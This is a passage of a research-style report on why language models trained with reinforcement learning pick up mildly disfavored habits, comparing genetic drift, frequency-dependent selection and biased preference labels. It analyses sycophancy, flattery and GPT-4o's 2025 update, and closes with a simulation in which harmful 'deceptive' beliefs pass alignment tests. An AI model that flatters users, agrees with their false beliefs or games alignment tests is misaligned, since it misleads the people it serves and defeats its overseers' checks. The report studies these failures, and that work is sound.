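In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a natural gradient learner to choose between two arms with fixed rewards of 1 and 0. They ran it 100 times, for 200 steps each, at three learning rates. It got stuck on the arm with a reward of 0 in 5, 14 and 22 percent of runs, from the lowest learning rate to the highest. A learner can therefore get stuck even when the rewards have no noise and one choice is clearly better.

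The problem came from the baseline, a number that the algorithm subtracts from each reward before the update. Chung and colleagues set it to −1, so even a reward of 0 became positive, and each choice of the worthless arm made the learner more likely to choose it again. They call this committal behavior. With any fixed baseline between 0 and 1, choosing the worthless arm makes the learner less likely to choose it again, and the learner ends up choosing the better arm.

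The second example, which is closer to the case of a mildly disfavored behavior, has three arms with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The baseline that minimizes the noise in the updates can fall below 0.7. When it does, choosing the second-best arm reinforces that choice, and some runs settle on it. A different baseline, which makes the updates noisier, always leads to the best arm. So reducing the noise in the updates doesn't by itself prevent a learner from settling on a worse option.

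GRPO uses the group's average score as its baseline, which always lies between the best and worst scores in the group. This avoids the two-armed trap. But if a group happens to contain no responses of the best kind, the second-best kind can still score above the average and become more common.

In *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) proved that a natural gradient learner without a baseline has a positive probability of committing to any given arm, even if it observes every reward exactly. The probability that an ordinary gradient learner approaches the best arm tends to one.

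The natural and ordinary gradients differ when the learner happens to keep choosing the same bad arm. With the natural gradient, the probability of choosing another arm shrinks exponentially as the streak goes on. These probabilities add up to a finite total, so the streak may never end. With the ordinary gradient, the probability of choosing another arm after t choices shrinks no faster than 1/t. The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so the learner is certain to try another arm eventually.

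Mei and colleagues also proved that this trade-off between speed and safety is unavoidable without outside information about which arm is best. Any method whose shortfall in reward shrinks faster than 1/t must then sometimes fail to find the best arm. This may matter in practice because they describe the natural gradient as the prototype for several widely used algorithms, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), on which GRPO is partly based.

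Later work showed that less aggressive updates can remove the danger. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that the natural gradient reaches the best arm with probability one if the baseline is the learner's current average reward and the steps are suitably small. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without this baseline, so the benefit can't come from lower variance. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proves that the ordinary gradient reaches the best arm with a constant learning rate, and that its shortfall shrinks as 1/t. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee of reaching the best arm to constant learning rates of any size, provided that no two arms have exactly the same average reward.

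These proofs are consistent with the calculation in which N grows as a behavior becomes rare, and they are strong evidence against permanent fixation by chance under ordinary updates. But they describe what happens if training never stops, whereas developers stop after a limited number of updates. They also give each arm its own parameter, while a language model uses the same weights for every prompt.

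### When the more common answer wins without luck

Reinforcement learning often narrows the range of answers a model gives. This looks like fixation and could be caused by drift, but a rival explanation involves little or no luck.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, analyzed a bandit with several equally good arms and one bad one. They proved that GRPO and an older algorithm, REINFORCE, end up choosing a single good arm with probability one if the learning rate is small and there is no KL penalty. With ordinary gradient updates and no rescaling, the average push on an arm's logit, the raw score behind its probability, is

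η × arm's probability × (arm's reward − average reward)

Suppose a model gives one good answer 60 percent of the time, another good answer 30 percent of the time and a wrong answer 10 percent of the time. Good answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average reward is 0.9. The push is 0.06η on the first answer and 0.03η on the second. The more common answer gets the larger push even though the two are equally good, and its growing lead makes the next pushes more unequal.

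Dang and colleagues say this process starts by chance, when one of the good arms happens to get reinforced. *Rate or Fate?* studies the average dynamics with the noise removed. There, the good answer that was most common at the start always wins, so chance is needed only to break a tie between answers that start out equally common.

An invented example shows how this could help a behavior that raters mildly dislike. Suppose a model agrees with a small mistake 70 percent of the time, corrects it 20 percent of the time and produces nonsense 10 percent of the time, with rewards of 0.92, 1 and 0 respectively. The average reward is 0.844. By the formula above, the push is about 0.053η on agreement and 0.031η on correction, so agreement becomes more likely relative to correction despite its lower reward. This lasts only while nonsense is common enough to hold down the average. Once the nonsense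 is gone, agreement earns less than the average reward and correction begins to recover, though slowly if it has become rare.

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude instead that under GRPO, equally rewarded answers keep their relative shares on average, though those shares can drift by chance. They derive a Wright-Fisher equation for training on batches of B samples, with noise proportional to 1/√B. They predict that the most common correct answer will take over under STaR, which trains a model on its own successful solutions, but that correct answers will become more equal in probability under DPO.

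The disagreement about GRPO arises because the papers assume different forms of the update. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar start from the replicator form, in which two answers with equal rewards grow at the same relative rate. *Rate or Fate?* and Dang and colleagues use ordinary gradient updates, which favor whichever answer the model already gives more often. So when a model narrows its choice among equally good answers, drift is the natural explanation under the replicator form, where Kimura's formula works best, while self-reinforcement is the natural explanation under ordinary gradient updates.

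Experiments have not yet settled which matters more in language models. Dang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem on a set of grade-school math problems and found that a 2-billion-parameter model came to put most of its probability on a single line of reasoning. But this happened during supervised training on example solutions, before any reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test their theorem. When they applied reinforcement learning to a smaller model, accuracy on a single attempt improved, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeded sometimes fell, and either explanation could account for that.

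Starting frequency and luck can also combine to entrench a behavior. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that training can reward a good answer only if the model produces it. In a sample of 16 responses, an answer with a probability of 20 percent appears at least once 97 percent of the time, while one with a probability of 1 percent appears only 15 percent of the time. They also prove that when training rewards every correct answer, each gains in proportion to its starting probability. That alone would preserve the mix of correct answers, so in their model the loss of variety must come from correct answers that the sample missed.

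Group size matters most when groups are very small. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) predicts that GRPO with two samples per question would collapse onto the majority answer in a dataset of opinion questions and leave the model worse than before training.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies a model that learns without outside labels and shares a parameter across many problems. In its simulations, random noise creates a small initial imbalance, and self-reinforcement magnifies it until the model gives the same answer to every problem. Larger groups needed somewhat more magnification before they collapsed, which fits the idea that their lower noise creates a smaller initial imbalance. Shared weights can therefore spread a chance behavior from a few prompts to many others, an effect that is missed when each prompt is treated as a separate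 bandit problem.

### Training on a model's own output

Chance errors can also accumulate across models when each one learns from text that the previous one wrote. *Structural Drift* describes the simplest version. A learner flips a biased coin a fixed number of times, estimates the bias from the results and passes a coin with that estimated bias to the next learner. This is the Wright-Fisher model without selection, and the chain ends with a coin that always lands on the same side. But if the learners can also represent order, an alternating sequence of heads and tails passes down the chain unchanged, with both sides still at 50 percent. How much a pattern drifts therefore depends on what the learner can represent.

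In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) suggest that drift explains why language models lose variety when they train on their own output. Rare words are missing from one model's text, so the next model never learns them.

Yoon and colleagues' own experiments, however, point to selection rather than drift. They repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures, and quality fell sharply within six rounds in every setting they tried. Colors became saturated and patterns repeated when the generator was set to follow its prompts strongly, while images blurred when it was set to follow them weakly. Drift has no preferred direction, so it can't explain such a predictable pattern. They modeled the strong setting as breeding that keeps only the top 5 percent of images.

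A few rounds of retraining would cause little drift in a common behavior of a language model. Suppose each round uses 300 new examples from the previous model, the behavior appears in 5 percent of them, and nothing favors or disfavors it. Its share then changes by about 1.3 percentage points in a typical round and 2.8 points over five rounds. Either the behavior or its alternative would disappear after around 120 rounds on average.

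A sample is more likely to miss rare behaviors. If the model corrects small mistakes in 0.5 percent of its responses, there is a 22 percent chance that a sample of 300 contains no corrections. The next model would then have no examples of correction to learn from in that round, although it might still correct some mistakes because of its earlier training.

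## Behaviors whose advantage depends on how common they are

In the calculations so far, a disfavored behavior has the same disadvantage whether it is rare or common. In nature, the advantage of many traits depends on how common they are. Cooperators, for example, do well among other cooperators but badly among cheats. Evolutionary game theory studies such traits, and one of its best-known results, the one-third rule, describes when chance can help a trait that starts out at a disadvantage. If the rule applied to preference training, some disfavored behaviors would take over more often than Kimura's formula predicts. The rule doesn't change that prediction when raters simply compare two behaviors, but it could if their preferences changed as a behavior spread.

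### A game in a finite population

Suppose each individual plays strategy A or strategy B, and earns a payoff that depends on the opponent's strategy:

| | Against A | Against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | a | b |
| B earns | c | d |

Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, review models that put such a game into a population of fixed size N. The most common is a version of the Moran process, which replaces one individual at a time:

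1. Work out each individual's average payoff, π, against the rest of the population.
2. Turn it into a fitness of 1 − w + wπ.
3. Pick one individual to reproduce, with probability proportional to fitness.
4. Put its offspring in the place of an individual picked at random.

The intensity of selection, w, ranges from 0 to 1. When w is 0, payoffs have no effect and only drift remains. In an infinitely large population, w affects only the speed of evolution, but in a small one it also affects how often the worse strategy wins.

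The usual measure is the probability that a single A among N − 1 B's eventually takes over. If A is neutral, this probability equals its starting share, 1/N. Selection helps A take over if the probability is higher than 1/N.

### The one-third rule

In a coordination game, each strategy does better than its rival against opponents who play it (a > c and d > b). A then loses ground while it is rare and gains ground once its share passes a tipping point,

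x* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d)

In an infinitely large population, a few A's could never spread. *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) shows that they can in a finite one. If selection is weak and the population is large enough, a single A takes over with a probability above 1/N whenever x* is below one third, which in terms of payoffs means a + 2b > c + 2d.

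Nowak and colleagues' main example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Strategy A is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Strategy B always defects. If a game lasts four rounds on average, the payoffs a, b, c and d are 12, 3, 8 and 4, and the tipping point is 20 percent. In a population of 100 with w = 0.001, their approximation gives a single tit-for-tat player a 1.03 percent chance of taking over, compared with 1 percent for a neutral newcomer. If games last only 2.5 rounds on average, the payoffs are 7.5, 1.5, 6.5 and 2.5, the tipping point rises to 50 percent, and the chance of taking over drops to 0.98 percent. The newcomer earns less than the defectors around it in both cases, but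 selection still improves its chance of taking over in the longer game.

These effects are small because the rule describes slight departures from neutrality. In the four-round game with weak selection, tit-for-tat also needs a population of at least ten to exceed its neutral odds. But in a very large population, selection against it while it is rare becomes too strong for chance to overcome.

Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak (2007), in *The one-third law of evolutionary dynamics*, explain where the third comes from. They follow a neutral newcomer's descendants until they take over or die out, and count only the steps that change the number of A's. An average of 2(N − j)/N of these steps happen while there are j A's, so most happen while A is rare. Across all these steps, A's average share of the population is one third. Both strategies therefore meet B twice as often as A, and earn (a + 2b)/3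 and (c + 2d)/3 on average. The rule compares these two averages. Pfaffelhuber and Vogt (2012), in *Populations under frequency-dependent selection and genetic drift*, restate the rule by saying that A is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer if it is the fitter strategy when it makes up a third of the population.

A behavior in a language model rarely starts as a single copy. If it starts at a share p of a large population, the threshold for x* becomes (1 + p)/3, which follows from rearranging a formula in Traulsen and Hauert. The threshold is 0.35 for a behavior that starts at 5 percent and 0.5 for one that starts at 50 percent.

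The rule holds only when N times w is much smaller than 1. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that stronger selection makes the requirement on the tipping point stricter, so a single newcomer whose tipping point is above one third never beats its neutral odds of 1/N. *The limits of weak selection and large population size* (Sample and Allen, 2016) shows that the order of the two limits also matters. If the population becomes large before selection becomes weak, no strategy that is disadvantaged when rare can beat 1/N.

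The rule has other exceptions. The general proof covers populations in which individuals have broadly similar reproductive success. *Genealogies and inference for populations with highly skewed offspring distributions* (Birkner and Blath, 2019) reviews the different mathematics that applies when a few parents produce much of the next generation. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) constructs cases that break the rule, including one in which the probability of copying a rival depends on the cube of the payoff difference. Simulations in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) show that the rule can also fail in a growing population.

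### Why two behaviors don't make a coordination game

To apply the rule to preference training, let A be the disfavored behavior and let each payoff be the probability that raters prefer one response to another. A response has an even chance against another of its own kind, so a and d are both 1/2. With a margin of δ against the behavior, b is 1/2 − δ and c is 1/2 + δ. This match between payoffs and win rates is original, as is the short calculation that follows. If a share x of the model's responses show the behavior, the average payoffs are

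A: x/2 + (1 − x)(1/2 − δ) = 1/2 − δ + δx

B: x(1/2 + δ) + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2 + δx

A's payoff is lower than the alternative's by δ at every value of x. As the behavior spreads, its responses are compared with the better alternative less often, so they lose less often. But the alternative is also compared with the behavior more often, so it wins more often, and the two effects cancel.

There is no tipping point, since the denominator of x* is zero. The payoff condition for the one-third rule becomes 3/2 − 2δ > 3/2 + δ, which is false for any positive margin. Game theorists call this case "equal gains from switching", and Traulsen and Hauert show that its fixation probabilities can match those of a variant with constant fitness. Sample and Allen point out that a constant-fitness variant has a fixation probability above 1/N only if it has an advantage, whatever the population size. So the rule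 favors only the behavior that raters prefer, and Kimura's formula already covers the role of chance. A Bradley-Terry reward model gives the same result more directly, because the score it gives a response doesn't depend on what else the language model tends to produce.

GRPO complicates this slightly because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, which depends on the mix of responses. *Rate or Fate?* calculates that, with a pass/fail grader, the average reward gap between good and bad responses after normalization is J/σ, where J measures how much better than chance the grader is and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With a perfect grader, the gap is 2 when half the responses are good and about 10 when 1 percent or 99 percent are. The size of the advantage therefore varies a lot with the mix, but its sign is always the same as J's.

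In the caption example, even the size of the advantage hardly varies, because the gap of 0.08 between the two behaviors raises the rewards' standard deviation of about 1 by less than a tenth of a percent. Ohtsuki and colleagues also provide a test that works however the advantage varies with x. Under weak selection, a newcomer is more likely to take over than it would be without selection if the advantage, weighted by 1 − x and added up over all shares from 0 to 1, is positive. An advantage that is negative at every share fails this test, so normalization doesn't make selection help a disfavored behavior.

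*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used an equation like the replicator equation to predict how common various behaviors would become during reinforcement learning. The inputs were each behavior's starting share and its advantage under the reward, measured in within-group standard deviations. The predictions were more accurate than those from starting share alone, which suggests that such a simple description of selection can be useful in practice, although this does not directly test whether advantages stay constant.

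### What could make frequency matter

Raters might get used to a style. A chatbot that opens every answer with praise may grate at first but seem normal later, so that an answer without praise feels cold. Suppose raters reject such praise by a margin of 0.02 while it is rare and favor it by 0.05 once it is universal, with the margin changing steadily in between. The tipping point is then 0.02/0.07, or about 29 percent, which is below one third, so the one-third rule favors the behavior. In general, the rule favors a single newcomer if the eventual liking is more than twice the initial dislike.

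This would make chance more dangerous, because the behavior would only have to pass the tipping point by luck. After that, raters' preferences would make it more common. But this could happen only if a developer kept collecting judgments while the model changed. Labels in a fixed dataset don't change when a later model shows the behavior more often, and neither does a reward model that is kept fixed throughout training.

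Raters might also tire of a style. If they favored praise by 0.02 while it was rare and disfavored it by 0.06 once it was universal, selection would push its share toward 25 percent from either side, and the behavior would persist without any luck. Chance could still eventually eliminate it, but Traulsen and Hauert note that in games of this type, the average time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially with population size.

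Both possibilities are hypotheses. Nobody seems to have measured how raters' preference for a behavior changes as it becomes more common in the responses they see.

Preferences can also run in a circle. Suppose raters prefer blunt answers to flattering ones, flattering answers to cautious ones, and cautious answers to blunt ones, each by the margin δ. If the reward for a response is its win rate against the model's current responses, the advantage of bluntness over the average response is

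δ × (share of flattering answers − share of cautious answers)

In a rock-paper-scissors game, each strategy's advantage is positive or negative depending on the mix of strategies in the population. *Multi-strategy evolutionary games* explains that one of the three strategies eventually takes over in a finite population without mutation. If all three start out equally common, symmetry gives each a one-third chance of taking over, however strong the raters' preferences are.

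A Bradley-Terry reward model can't represent circular preferences. Trained on equal numbers of votes for each pair, it would give all three styles the same score. Drift would then determine which one prevailed, even though raters had a clear preference in every comparison. The closest evidence for such circles is the slight excess of circular preferences that Xing found on Chatbot Arena. But Xing's analysis compares whole models, and the excess has other possible explanations, so circles among specific behaviors also remain a hypothesis.

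### How long a nearly neutral behavior lasts

A behavior can also survive because training stops before chance or selection has removed it.

Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, calculated how long a newcomer's descendants take, on average, to die out or take over the population in the Moran process. They count time in single replacements, and N replacements make a generation in a population of size N. For one neutral newcomer in a population of 100, the average is about 5 generations, because most newcomers' descendants die out almost at once. The few that take over need 99 generations on average.

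A small constant disadvantage makes a takeover less likely but, to a first approximation, doesn't change how long it takes. A disadvantage that shrinks or reverses as the variant spreads makes a successful takeover faster. But when a variant always has an advantage that fades as it spreads, a successful takeover is slower than for a neutral variant, at least while selection is weak.

For a language model, the natural unit of time is the update. The following estimates are original and use the replicator form of the update from the previous section, again with groups of eight responses, a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward variance of 1. They treat the behavior as exactly neutral. The average time until one of two behaviors is gone is then

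(2G / η²v) × [−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the starting share. For a behavior that starts at 50 percent, this is about 1,100 updates. After 1,410 updates, the length of the training runs in *Rate or Fate?*, there would still be a 26 percent chance that the model showed both behaviors.

A neutral behavior that starts at 5 percent disappears 95 percent of the time, after about 250 updates on average. In the other 5 percent of cases it takes over, but needs about 1,560 updates on average, which is longer than a full run of 1,410. A developer might therefore find at the end of the run that a behavior is still spreading by chance.

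Selection is also slow at this scale. With a reward gap of 0.01, which is nearly neutral under these settings, selection alone would need about 2,900 updates to reduce a behavior from 50 to 5 percent. Raising the learning rate to 0.5 would make selection 5 times faster but drift 25 times faster, so the average wait for a neutral behavior that starts at 50 percent would fall from 1,100 updates to 44. Ordinary gradient updates slow down whenever one behavior becomes rare, so a nearly neutral behavior would usually last longer under them than these figures suggest.

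## The view that biased labels, not chance, favor the behavior

In the calculations so far, raters mildly dislike the behavior, and it survives through luck or because training stops too early. The main rival explanation is label bias, a systematic tendency of raters to favor a behavior that the developer doesn't want, which makes the margin δ negative. People enjoy agreement and may mistake confidence for knowledge or length for effort, and a model trained on their judgments picks up the corresponding faults.

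When labels are biased, more data makes the problem worse. Suppose raters prefer agreement with a small mistake 52 percent of the time. The majority of labels then favors agreement in 76 percent of datasets with 300 informative pairs and in nearly all datasets with 10,000. A developer who blamed chance and bought more labels would reinforce the behavior. Bias also more easily explains why sycophancy appears in models from so many developers, since independent chance errors would rarely all favor the same behavior.

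### How a tilted reward changes a model

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia trace how biased votes make a model more sycophantic. They first take the reward as given and ask what optimization does with it. Let g be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The exact solution of preference training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and divides by Z. It follows that

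change in the average of g = Cov(g, exp(r/λ)) / Z

The covariance is positive if, among the starting model's responses, the ones that agree tend to have higher values of exp(r/λ). Agreement becomes more common in exactly that case. If p is the starting share of agreeing responses, W₁ their average value of exp(r/λ) and W₀ the average for the rest, the change equals

p(1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀) / Z

A model that never agrees with a particular falsehood therefore gives training nothing to amplify.

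The covariance formula has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation, a general description of evolution that George Price published in 1970. (The comparison is this report's own.) In Price's equation, selection changes a trait's average by the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. In the covariance formula, g corresponds to the trait, exp(r/λ) to fitness and Z to average fitness.

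Biologists can apply Price's equation to the number of offspring that each individual actually left, which depends partly on luck. The formula for language models likewise holds for any reward, whether the reward reflects a real preference among raters or an accident in 300 votes. A positive covariance between a behavior and the reward therefore predicts that training will amplify the behavior, but it doesn't show whether bias or chance produced the covariance.

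When the KL penalty is strong, exp(r/λ) is nearly linear in r and only average rewards matter. Agreement then becomes more common if agreeing responses score higher on average than corrections. When the penalty is weak, a few responses with unusually high rewards can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing response receives a reward of 0.1, while nine out of ten corrections receive 0 and the tenth receives 0.2. A model that starts at 50 percent agreement rises to 62 percent with λ = 0.1, but falls to 6 percent with λ = 0.02 because training then concentrates on the corrections that score 0.2. Conversely, a reward model that scores corrections higher on average can still make a model more sycophantic if it gives very high scores to a few agreeing responses.

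### From votes to a tilted reward

The second half of the theory is about where the tilt comes from. Only pairs with one agreeing response and one correction (the informative pairs of earlier sections) can show it directly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia measure bias by converting the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response in each such pair to log-odds, then averaging the log-odds across pairs.

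If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the gap in average reward, so its sign determines whether weak optimization increases sycophancy. If preferences don't quite fit the Bradley-Terry model, the result still holds as long as the bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on these pairs.

Agreement can win most votes against corrections and still have a lower average reward, because the reward depends on log-odds. Suppose 90 percent of agreeing responses beat corrections by 60 to 40, and the other 10 percent lose by 99 to 1. Agreement wins 54 percent of the votes, but its average log-odds are about −0.09. In practice, this lower average does little to stop training from favoring agreement. With λ = 0.1, training would discard the losing responses and keep the winning ones, and agreement would rise from 50 to 98 percent if all corrections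 earned the same reward.

This half of the theory assumes unlimited data, because it takes the true preference probabilities as known. In a real dataset, the measured bias combines raters' actual taste with sampling error. In the earlier example of 300 informative pairs, the sampling error was larger than the margin.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest two reasons why raters might favor agreement. An agreeing response can feel more supportive, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Raters may also share the user's misconception and prefer the response that matches it. They conjecture that, if the second reason matters, bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as on Chatbot Arena.

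### Tests on existing reward models

To find out how common tilted rewards are, they added social pressure to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer but expressed doubt about it. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with the model told to support the user and 64 with it told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

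On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the reward models gave agreeing responses a higher average score than corrective ones. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user asked whether the model was sure.

Some of these exceptions may not reflect a preference for agreement. The instruction to support the user could have produced warmer or more assertive prose, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for length or sentiment. With 64 responses in each group, the standard error of the measured gap is nearly a fifth of a standard deviation in the scores, so a tiny gap could come out positive or negative by chance. Not every prompt contained a falsehood, either. In one, the user asked for the model's favorite color and guessed blue.

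The next test used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where the reward favored agreement and decreased on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than before training.

These results strongly support the first half of the theory, that optimization amplifies whatever the reward favors. They are weaker evidence for the second half, that biased labels caused the reward to favor the behavior, because the experiment started with trained reward models and did not measure raters' preferences on the same pairs. Shared surface features or chance in the labels could have had the same effect.

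The proposed remedy works whatever the cause. It subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of responses that agree with a false belief:

penalty = λ × ln(W₁/W₀), or zero if W₁ is smaller than W₀

Of all the ways to stop agreement from rising above its starting rate, this one changes the trained model least, as measured by KL divergence. If the votes in the caption example were 52 to 48 for the wrong year, the penalty would be 0.08, exactly canceling the gap. In practice, a developer would use a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which guarantees only that average agreement across those prompts doesn't rise above its starting rate.

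The penalty only prevents an increase, so it leaves any sycophancy the starting model already had. It also depends on a reliable detector of agreement, and training against a detector can teach a model to exploit the detector's mistakes. For minor habits, the most important limitation is that the developer has to know which behavior to penalize. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia have not tested the penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

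### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favor agreeable responses, so the new signal had probably made the problem worse.

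A shortage of ratings is an unlikely explanation, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A small user trial before the release didn't catch the fault. Users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if their taste was the source of the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks and went ahead with the release.

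The role of the weights is easy to see in the replicator equation. Suppose one reward signal favors correction and another favors agreement. The share x of responses that agree then changes on average by

mean change = η × (weighted gap for agreement − weighted gap for correction) × x(1 − x)

In an invented example, the main signal favors correction by 0.08 and user ratings favor agreement by 0.12. With weights of 80 and 20 percent, the combined reward favors correction by 0.04. With equal weights, it favors agreement by 0.02, so selection now pushes toward agreement even though no one's preferences have changed.

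As with a mistaken majority in the labels, reducing chance then helps the fault spread. By Kimura's formula, a behavior that starts at 5 percent and has an advantage of 0.02 takes over in 15 percent of runs if N, the counterpart of population size, is 80, as in the earlier example with groups of eight. It takes over in 47 percent of runs if N is 320, and in 96 percent if N is 1,600.

GPT-4o's sycophancy was so severe that OpenAI recognized it within days of release. The same mechanism could produce milder faults that nobody notices, but the episode doesn't show how often that happens.

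### Preferences for confidence, format and flattery

Preference datasets clearly favor some questionable habits. In HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, Movva and colleagues found that expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. The two responses differed in this way in 23 percent of pairs. A dataset of 60,000 pairs would then have 13,800 informative pairs with a margin of about 0.07, and chance would practically never reverse the majority.

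Whether this is a bias is less clear, because raters may be right to mark down a response that dodges a question it could have answered. But Movva and colleagues point out that a model may learn to avoid all expressions of uncertainty, including justified ones. Their estimates are correlations and don't prove that uncertainty itself caused the losses, but a model can still learn from a correlation.

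Formatting also has large effects. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points after adjusting for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar preference in the training data of their four reward models. When only one response had a list, raters chose it 65.5 percent of the time. On the rewritten pairs that differed mainly in structure, the reward models favored the structured version 89.5 percent of the time. Human judges usually favored it too, so the reward models had learned a preference that people share. The reward models also favored versions padded with extra words 60.1 percent of the time.

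For flattery, human judges chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models tended to do the same. Language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded) chose it about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Labels from AI judges can therefore contain a strong bias that human raters don't share. But the human figure is based on 100 pairs, which gives it a standard error of about 5 points, so people could have a moderate preference either way.

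Movva and colleagues also tested the effect of reversing biased labels. Voters on Chatbot Arena often rejected a response that refused an unsafe request and chose one that complied. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which the two responses differed most in this way, then trained a reward model. Accuracy on a set of safety comparisons rose from 8.9 percent to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent, and the model's other abilities did not measurably suffer. Because the number of labels stayed the same, this is good evidence that the direction of the labels, rather than their quantity, had caused the low accuracy.

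A correction can also overshoot. Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs by rewriting rejected responses to show an unwanted feature. Training on these pairs reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, including a drop of 22.8 points for vagueness. But disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, because the original reward models already favored flattery somewhat less than people did.

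### Habits that spread with popular ones

A behavior can also spread because it tends to accompany something raters like, even if they don't care about the behavior itself. Suppose raters prefer detailed responses by 60 to 40 and are indifferent to flattery. Suppose also that 70 percent of a model's flattering responses are detailed, compared with 50 percent of its other responses. A random flattering response will then beat a random non-flattering one 52 percent of the time. These votes look like a mild preference for flattery, and collecting more of them makes the pattern clearer instead of removing it.

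The effect depends on what the reward model learns. If it correctly attributes the advantage to detail, flattery increases only until nearly every response is detailed. In this example, the odds of flattery can rise by a factor of at most 1.4, which would take a model from flattering in 50 percent of responses to 58 percent, however weak the KL penalty is. If the reward model wrongly attributes the advantage to flattery and rewards it directly, a weak enough penalty takes the rate close to 100 percent. Flattery could spread even if raters mildly disliked it, provided it was correlated strongly enough with detail.

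Biologists call the first process genetic hitchhiking. When a beneficial mutation spreads through a population, variants close to it on the same chromosome spread too, even if they have no effect or are slightly harmful. Recombination, which shuffles stretches of DNA between chromosomes, can break the association. The counterpart of recombination in preference training is a supply of responses that are detailed or flattering but not both.

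According to *Molecular Population Genetics*, the neutral theory predicts that genetic diversity should rise in proportion to population size, but species with very different population sizes have fairly similar diversity. Hitchhiking offered an answer to this old puzzle. In *The neutral theory in an infinite population*, Gillespie (2000) argued that repeated hitchhiking creates random changes that resemble drift even in an infinitely large population. Gillespie called this force genetic draft. The randomness comes from which variants happen to sit next to a beneficial mutation, so it doesn't average out as the population grows.

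A larger population can even help slightly harmful mutations spread. *Similar rates of protein adaptation in Drosophila miranda and D. melanogaster* reviews Gillespie's simulations, in which such mutations on their own spread less often in larger populations, as Ohta's theory predicts, but could spread more often when a linked site on the chromosome was adapting.

Some of the odd habits that models acquire are probably more like genetic draft, in which a gene spreads because it is linked to a favored one, than genetic drift. Which habits accompany favored qualities such as detail or warmth may be an accident of the model that wrote the responses. Collecting more votes on that model's responses would not remove the accident, but adding responses from models with different habits might. The effect therefore looks like bias within one dataset, where it persists however many votes there are,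 but more like chance across datasets with different responses.

### A simulation of harmful beliefs that pass tests

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studied similar processes in populations of models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value to the world and a score on an alignment test. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it is harmful but scores well. Models with higher test scores are more likely to become parents of the next generation, and true value has no direct effect on reproduction.

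The quality of the test matters most. At the end of the simplest simulation, deceptive beliefs averaged 35 percent of all beliefs when test scores and true value were uncorrelated, and zero when they were perfectly correlated. The strength of selection made little difference, with the final share staying between 19 and 21 percent across all the settings Eicher tried.

In another version, beliefs came from three clusters. Helpful and deceptive beliefs scored equally well on average, while neutral beliefs scored lower. Deceptive beliefs ended at 31.8 percent of the total when they started at 10 percent, and at 55.3 percent when they started at 50 percent. Selection removed the neutral beliefs but did not favor helpful or deceptive beliefs over the other, so their final shares depended on chance and starting frequency.

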